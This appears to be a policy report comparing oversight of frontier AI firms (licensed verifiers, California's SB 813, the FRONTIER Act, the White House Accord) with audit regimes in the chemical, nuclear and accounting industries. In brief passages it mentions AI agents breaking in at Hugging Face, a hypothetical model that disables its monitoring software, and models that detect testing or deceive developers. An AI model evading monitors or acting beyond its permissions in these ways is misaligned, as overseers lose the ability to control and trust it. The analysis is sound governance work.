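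In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept this form but think its success depends on details that nobody has settled, starting with funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the institutions whose bonds they rated, and an industry-funded AI body could lose the public's trust in the same way. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can also develop conflicts of interest over time.

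They would therefore separate three jobs. People who took no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. For example, RAND, which has experience with classified research, could be paired with a civil liberties group.

Their most useful idea is to tie funding to model access. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement covering both its payments and the evaluators' access to its models, including those it uses only internally. At present, a company can grant access to one release and refuse it for the next. It could also keep granting access while cutting the budget, much as Meta reduced its support for the Oversight Board. A single agreement would prevent a company from quietly dropping either commitment. The company could still leave the agreement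 entirely, so the arrangement would be much stronger once membership became a condition of selling models.

Such a body would also be a prime target for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading company. Nguyen and colleagues want officials to decide in advance which findings to publish, which to give only to the company and which to classify. Otherwise security agencies may classify more and more findings, and the public would learn little from a body meant to reassure it.

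### Verifiers that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their plan, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. Government agencies struggle to hire AI experts and to update detailed rules, while private regulators can pay more and would have a reason to invent better tests.

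Suppose a government decides that a company's models may pose at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. Three verifiers apply for licences, each explaining how it would measure the risk, and the government approves all three. An AI company then compares them. The first takes four months to examine a model and often demands changes, the second takes three weeks and rarely objects, and the third falls in between.

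The second verifier might be better at the job. If its engineers have automated tests that used to take months, the company saves time and the public is just as safe. Hadfield and Clark hoped for this kind of competition. But the second verifier might also be faster because it checks less carefully. The company has little reason to mind, because it is buying approval and the people who might die in a disaster are not the verifier's customers. If enough companies choose the lenient verifier, the strict one has to relax its tests or close.

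The government might not notice the leniency for years. Suppose the lenient verifier approves companies whose yearly risk of causing a disaster is 1 in 200, five times the limit. If it serves five such companies for five years, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.995 to the power of 25, or about 88 per cent. For a verifier whose clients are exactly at the limit, the chance is about 98 per cent. Both verifiers would probably have no disasters on their records, and the lenient one could also advertise its low prices.

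A licensing authority therefore can't rely on the record of disasters. It has to test the verifiers, for instance by re-examining a random sample of the models they approve, or by giving each verifier a model with a known hidden fault to see who finds it. It can also make verifiers less dependent on their clients by assigning one to each company, or by letting companies choose but requiring them to keep the same verifier for several years and publicly justify any change. A common pool of company fees, like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues want for supervisors, would also protect verifiers' income.

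The authority must also be willing to withdraw a licence, which is hard in a market with perhaps six large customers and three verifiers. Withdrawing one verifier's licence would leave two companies without the approval they need by law, and the other verifiers might have no staff to spare. Officials would be tempted to issue a warning instead. Licensing more verifiers than the market needs would reduce this problem, but each verifier would then have fewer clients and more reason to please those it has.

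Overseeing private verifiers takes expert staff in government, which licensing was supposed to make less necessary. Checking three verifiers should still take fewer people than testing every AI model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* concludes that licensed verifiers would depend on a properly funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models. Third Way considers the office's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically even now.

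### California's voluntary scheme

California's SB 813 started out close to Hadfield and Clark's model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much the bill changed across versions. Originally, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models as safe. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped developers defend against injury lawsuits. The court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.

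That version made the risk of lenient verifiers especially serious, since a company could have bought some protection from lawsuits along with a verifier's approval. The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit behind it, planned to reintroduce it with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

By July 2026 the bill no longer included the legal protection, and it proposed a state commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the commission's seven planned members: two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, one representative each for civil society and workers, and the heads of the state's accountancy board and justice department or their delegates. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. On 24 August legislators removed the commission and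 its standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the amendment but still called the rest of the bill premature.

On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets verifiers charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Verifiers propose their own methods. In a lawsuit, an audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

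California's licensing scheme neither requires companies to hire a verifier nor offers them the original incentive to do so. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and a companion measure, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The agency has until January 2029 to set up the register, and unregistered auditors can keep working until then, although Gadinis wrote that California had "registered the inspectors".

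The scheme may still matter if others start to rely on it. An insurer could charge less to companies that hire a designated verifier, and other states could accept the verifier's reports. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) notes that Illinois passed a law in July requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The Illinois law creates a duty to be audited, but the first steps toward identifying qualified auditors are in a separate California law.

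### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would combine the two. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, was among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) differs from California's law on nearly every point that gives an overseer power.

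| | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since September 2026 | Bill |
| Who licenses verifiers | The state's Government Operations Agency | An under secretary at the US Department of Commerce |
| Who must hire one | Nobody | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What verifiers judge | Risks, by methods they propose | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
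| Who chooses the verifier | The company | The company |
| Fines for companies | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Grounds for losing a licence | Include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity | Include loss of independence, obsolete methods and failures in the models verified |

Under the bill, an outside auditor would check once a year whether a company was following its own published safety framework. A separate, licensed verifier would judge whether that framework and the company's actual safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards out of the law so that verifiers can update them.

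A verifier would report at least every six months to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for the report to be softened first. The company would have 14 days to describe how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill lists fines for refusing access or failing to reply, but none for rejecting the verifier's advice. Regulations would have to set out when a company must take corrective action.

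A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then use an emergency power to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This would fill the largest gap in the voluntary agreements with embedded evaluators, who cannot stop any of these activities. But the final decision would be made by an official the president can dismiss, which is the problem Gadinis wants to avoid.

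The bill guards against lenient verifiers in several ways. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had spotted the fault and the company had ignored its advice. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and a federal watchdog would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. But companies would still choose their verifiers, and the bill's section on verification doesn't limit how often they may switch. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few small organisations would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the immunity gives verifiers one less reason to be careful.

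The bill's safety standard is its weakest point. Under a rule that only requires benefits to outweigh risks, a verifier who expects a model to help cure cancer could accept a great deal of danger, while a more pessimistic verifier could reject the same model. A company would prefer the optimist. Congress would in effect let private bodies chosen by the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A numerical limit, like the one in the earlier example, would let elected officials make that choice, although nobody can yet measure such small risks reliably. The Institute for Security and Technology found a related gap in a blueprint for a federal framework, whose evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

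OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), although a New York legislator has accused the company of working to weaken audit proposals in the states. But none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

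### The White House Accord

The Trump administration moved faster by asking companies for promises. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitoring, outside evaluation and board reviews. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check.

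Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could hire a reputable auditor to examine its finished products but leave out the agents it was still testing, which is where the trouble at OpenAI began. The licensing model prevents this by having the government set the outcome and approve the verifier's methods, neither of which the Accord requires.

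When AI executives proposed a common framework for setting standards at the G7 summit in June, Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) recommended accepting it on the condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that someone can enforce them.

Speed is the best argument for the Accord. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing, a year before California has to publish its criteria for verifiers. The White House also has more influence than the words "morally binding" suggest. Third Way observes that, through executive orders and export controls, the White House already decides in practice which models companies can release. Gadinis gives the example of Anthropic, which restricted its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April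 and widened access in July only after the federal government approved.

This informal power could make companies take the promises seriously, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. Companies cannot know in advance what the president will demand, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model for safety or for another reason. If the January standards are public and identical for all six companies, auditors can compare the companies, and Congress or a future standards board can adopt the text. Wheeler's objection will apply in full if each company writes its own standards.

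## What outside oversight achieved in other industries

Private inspectors and shared safety codes are fairly new to AI, but other industries have relied on them for decades. In a few cases, researchers have measured whether companies behaved better as a result.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 its main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

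The programme required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify how much pollution they had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

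King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, 130 of which belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

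Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In some of King and Lenox's statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once the models allowed for lasting differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

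The study's models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. It also leaves out worker safety and preparation for accidents, where the programme may have done more good. But in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase amounts to nearly four years of lost progress.

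King and Lenox suspect that careless companies joined to avoid scrutiny. If every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies deserve pressure, and those that escape it have less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

The industry's representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that there was also a security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. Yet *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which analysed 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Companies hired their own certifiers, who mainly examined management systems and did not have to show that pollution had fallen.

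The association also had a panel of outside advisers. A former member writes in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and its short-lived successor in 2006.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise an outside check comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently did not take all the required samples.

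Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
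- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also made surprise visits to plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes. These figures come from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants together.

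| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform eliminated about 80 per cent of the false passes. Auditors under the old system had also favoured numbers that would not attract attention. For particles in smoke, they placed 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

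Plants then began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the overall estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

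The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded it by less than 50 per cent.

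Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor who earned a higher fee but did not fear a second measurement could take the money and still file false reports, and random visits would do less good if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat nonetheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that prevents auditors and officials from influencing who audits whom.

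### When companies keep promises to police themselves

A company may also promise a regulator that it will look for its own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-policing under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The study examined which of these sites followed through with better compliance.

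Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that volunteers probably means to improve, whereas one that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. Regular inspection still gives both a reason to continue after the regulator moves on.

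Sites with a poor record were much less likely to follow through on their promises, so self-policing worked worst where the public most needed it. Unlike the Gujarat reform, which researchers assigned at random, these promises were voluntary, so the sites that made them may have differed from other sites in ways the data do not capture. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

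### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The institute sends teams, including experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and discusses the results at a private meeting of chief executives, where those whose plants did badly must face peers who know the industry well enough to recognise an excuse.

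Utilities have financial reasons, as well as fear of embarrassment, to run their plants safely. Their mutual insurer charges less for plants with good grades. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, potentially more than $100 million per reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident could have turned the public against every plant.

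The institute has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown the commission its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the institute needs this support. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

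Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and emergency shutdowns did become much rarer during the 1980s. But every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules over the same years. The utilities also had an advantage that few industries share, because most were regulated monopolies with their own territories and could help a neighbour fix a problem without losing customers.

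### American auditing before and after Enron

Until 2002, the American accounting profession largely policed the auditors of public companies itself. The large firms reviewed one another's work, and the Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, oversaw the reviews. Meanwhile, Enron, an energy company in Texas, was using partnerships to keep debts off its accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an auditor who upset Enron's managers could have lost the firm both fees.

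Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Weeks later, its auditor, Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte, had given its work a clean review. Firms that reviewed one another had little reason to be harsh, since each would eventually be reviewed itself. Unlike the nuclear utilities, they also did not have to pay when another firm failed.

Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members and supervises it, and companies must pay its fees. Duflo and colleagues note that the board decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. The 2002 law also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly,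 and Congress declined.

The board has made bad auditing much more visible. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Even so, the earlier peer reviews had rarely produced findings this critical.

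Inspections are less effective if auditors know in advance which audits will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees and one current employee. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Conditions that made a difference

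The table compares these arrangements by who pays the checker, who assigns it, whether failure becomes visible, whether companies share the cost of one another's accidents, and whether the state backs the checker.

| Arrangement | Who assigns and pays the checker | Is failure visible? | Shared cost? | Is the state behind it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | No outside checker | Emissions were public, but not compliance with the codes | Reputation only | No | Members improved no faster than others |
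| Gujarat, old system | The plant does both | Rarely | No | Yes, but with false information | Many false passes |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random assignment, payment from a pool | Yes, through surprise measurements | No | Yes | Honest reports and less pollution |
| Nuclear institute | The institute assigns, members fund it | To peers and insurers | Yes | Yes | Probably safer plants |
| Auditing before 2002 | The company does both | Usually after a collapse | Little | Weakly | Missed Enron |
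| Auditing since 2002 | The company does both, under a public board | Yes, through inspections | Little | Yes | Failures easier to find |

State backing is the condition with the strongest evidence. In both of the clearest successes, a regulator could close a plant, and in Gujarat pollution fell mainly where the regulator was likely to act. But the old Gujarat system also had such a regulator, so state power achieved little while the reports were false.

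Paying and assigning checkers independently of the company matters a great deal when each checker works for one company at a time. It matters less if someone else can expose a bad check, as the accounting board now does. Sharing the cost of accidents seems helpful but not essential, since the Gujarat reform worked without it. Shared costs gave nuclear utilities a reason to be strict with one another, which chemical companies apparently lacked because they shared only a reputation. But when the whole industry bears the cost of failed self-regulation, each company is tempted to let the others do the work, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

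Six arrangements are too few to establish a general rule about oversight, especially since several conditions often changed at once. But Andrew King, who has studied such programmes for years, reached similar conclusions. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he finds that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. They also give members a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change.

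### How far frontier AI fits

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Anthropic does not pay METR for its work inside the company, which is better than the old arrangement in Gujarat. But Anthropic chose METR, and the companies that signed the White House Accord are hiring their own auditors. Pooled funding for evaluators is still only a proposal, and even the FRONTIER Act would let companies choose their licensed verifiers.

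Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body would address the problem that let Andersen pass its peer review, but the KPMG affair suggests it would also need strict rules about its own staff.

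Failure is harder to detect in AI than in a factory's chimney emissions. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same place a few days later. Two competent teams evaluating an AI model may disagree because they asked it different questions, and there is no agreed way to decide which team is right. Audit visits in Gujarat were also scheduled in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. Surprise visits prevent this, but they may not work on a model that can detect from the test itself that it is being tested.

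AI companies share a reputation to some degree, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, so a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But they have nothing like the nuclear industry's shared insurance, and they compete for the same customers, so a company may gain from a rival's scandal. Governments could change this by making each company contribute when a rival's accident causes more damage than the rival can pay for. Every company would then want to know what the others were doing, although careful companies would complain, with some justice, about paying for careless ones.

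Government only partly backs AI oversight. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, and the White House can put heavy pressure on companies. But the Accord's promises came after government pressure, and in Short and Toffel's study, promises made under such pressure were less likely to be kept unless close inspection followed.

It helps that there are so few companies, because half a dozen chief executives can meet in one room, as nuclear executives do, and none of them can escape notice among hundreds of others. But random assignment achieves less when there are only a few qualified evaluators, because each is soon assigned to the same companies again and may come to depend on their goodwill. The small number of companies also makes results hard to measure, because six are too few for a comparison like the one Duflo and colleagues made between 233 reformed plants and 240 others.

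The speed of AI development is a greater difficulty. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so an inspector who returns after two years finds much the same machine, but a frontier company may replace its best model several times in that period. AI oversight therefore needs to be less like a yearly audit and more like the work of the nuclear commission's resident inspectors, who are at each plant every day. Embedding evaluators in AI companies is a step in that direction.

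The comparison fails most seriously when harm can't be undone. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal, utilities founded their institute after Three Mile Island, and Congress created the accounting board after Enron. Each time, enough survived for people to learn from the failure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or limit the decision beforehand. If an AI company loses control of a very dangerous model, people may not get the chance to design a better system afterwards.

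Gujarat reformed its audits without a disaster to prompt it. Its regulator already believed that the audits were useless and let researchers try an alternative. A government could do the same for AI by randomly assigning evaluators to a year's new models and having a second team re-test a fifth of the results without warning. With so few models, the findings would be rough, but they would show whether evaluators who choose their clients' tests and don't expect to be checked reach the same verdicts as evaluators who know their results may be re-tested.

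## How oversight without legal force compares with statute

In the industries where private oversight worked best, a regulator backed it. Frontier AI companies are now subject to some laws too, but American statutes mostly require them to disclose what they are doing, while leaving the decisions to them.

### What the law already requires

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

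Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that legislators risked writing bad rules into law if they acted early, but people might get hurt if they waited for better evidence. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but gives the state ways to check their claims. These checks should also produce evidence for later laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same approach.

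The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, as Mehta summarises in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still obey the act.

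| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
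| Outside checks | None required | None required | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel | General employment law | EU-wide whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

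The Illinois law, like New York's, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it obliges large developers to have an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

These laws have some surprising gaps. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so on that ground OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents did that. SB 53 also protects staff who take a warning to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a researcher fired for talking to one would have to look for protection elsewhere.

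Mehta points out that formal rules largely don't cover tools a company builds only for its own use, and that the two federal offices best placed to collect incident reports have no power to demand them. California is a partial exception because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

American fines are tiny next to the companies' income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its November securities filing. At that rate, it would earn New York's maximum fine for a first violation in about eight minutes. The European maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue. Even a small fine comes with a public finding that the company broke the law, which could worry customers and investors, but the money alone would not change a decision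 to launch.

### Three kinds of restraint side by side

| | Self-governance | Outside oversight without legal force | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The company's own decision | Consent, a contract or public standing | A legislature |
| Who is bound | The company, until it changes its mind | Companies that have agreed | Every company above the threshold |
| Power to compel information | Managers can order staff to answer | Whatever the contract grants, often nothing | Legal demands, within limits the statute sets |
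| Sanction | Discipline or dismissal | Publicity, resignation, occasionally a halt to a release | Fines, and in Europe withdrawal from the market |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days to months | Years to pass, then weeks or months to enforce |
| Expertise | Highest | High among evaluators, mixed elsewhere | Often thin, and dependent on budgets |
| Reach across borders | Wherever the company works | Wherever the company agrees | The jurisdiction, and foreigners who sell there |
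| Ease of repeal | A management decision | Withdrawal, or money running out | A new vote, or a higher law that overrides it |

The last row applies only to statutes, because other acts of government can be undone quickly. Mehta notes that by 2025 an executive order favouring deregulation had replaced President Biden's order on AI, and that the federal office for testing models was redirected towards standards and innovation that same year. An overseer with a five-year contract might have lasted longer than either Biden's order or the office's original role.

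### A launch with a finding unresolved

In a hypothetical case, a company is two weeks from launching a model, and an evaluator working inside the company has found that the model sometimes switches off the software monitoring it during long tasks. The company's engineers think a quirk of the test caused this, but nobody has had time to check.

If the company governs itself, managers use their own safety framework to decide whether to launch. They have the best information and could postpone the launch the same day. Companies do sometimes hold back. Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, and that the company said no incident had forced the delay. But managers could equally rewrite the framework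 or decide that it doesn't cover this finding, and the public might never find out.

When an outside evaluator is allowed to publish, managers know that its report will eventually mention an unresolved concern, even if they remove the technical details first. That gives them a reason to investigate, but the evaluator cannot make them delay a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could, if someone told its members in time. Anthropic's trustees would struggle to act within two weeks.

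Californian law would add limited duties. The company would have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It could not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If its framework promised to settle such findings before a launch, the attorney general could seek a fine if it broke that promise. Without such a promise, the company could launch lawfully, which gives it a reason to leave the promise out. In Illinois an auditor might criticise the decision a year later. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and order the company to restrict or withdraw it, though it would probably use these powers only after the launch.

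A committee at one private company therefore has the clearest authority to stop this launch in advance, and two attorneys general hold the company to its promise to obey the committee.

Mehta would make part of the decision automatic. The proposal borrows from bank regulation, which requires banks with riskier loans to hold more capital. An AI model would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or another independent audit, if it had more power, more autonomy or a wider reach, or if outsiders had barely tested it. The rule would weight each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by a fully independent tester would count in full if the tester had full access to the model's inner workings, but as only 100 if the tester could only send it questions. The exact numbers are guesses, and companies would learn to game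 them. But an automatic rule would make it harder to dismiss a worrying finding in the two weeks before a launch, when people at the company want it to be a false alarm.

### A lawful use that many people think is wrong

Law helps in a different way when the dispute is moral. For example, a police force might want an AI model to identify people who attended a protest, using location data the force had bought legally from a broker. Its lawyers might have found no statute against this.

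The AI company can refuse the same day under its own usage policy, but it can also change that policy if the contract is large enough. A moral adviser might persuade managers that the search would frighten people away from politics, and a board like Meta's could ask whether it was necessary and proportionate under human rights law. Either could make the company more determined to refuse, but a rival without such scruples could take the contract.

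A judge could do little about a lawful use of AI, but legislators could ban it, and the ban would apply to rival companies too. The EU has banned a few uses, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, but its AI Act exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes. Until a legislature acts, the only limits on a lawful use are those the company and its customers agree to, and a powerful customer may refuse.

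### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the next few weeks on a court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March an official ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. The decision also stops defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

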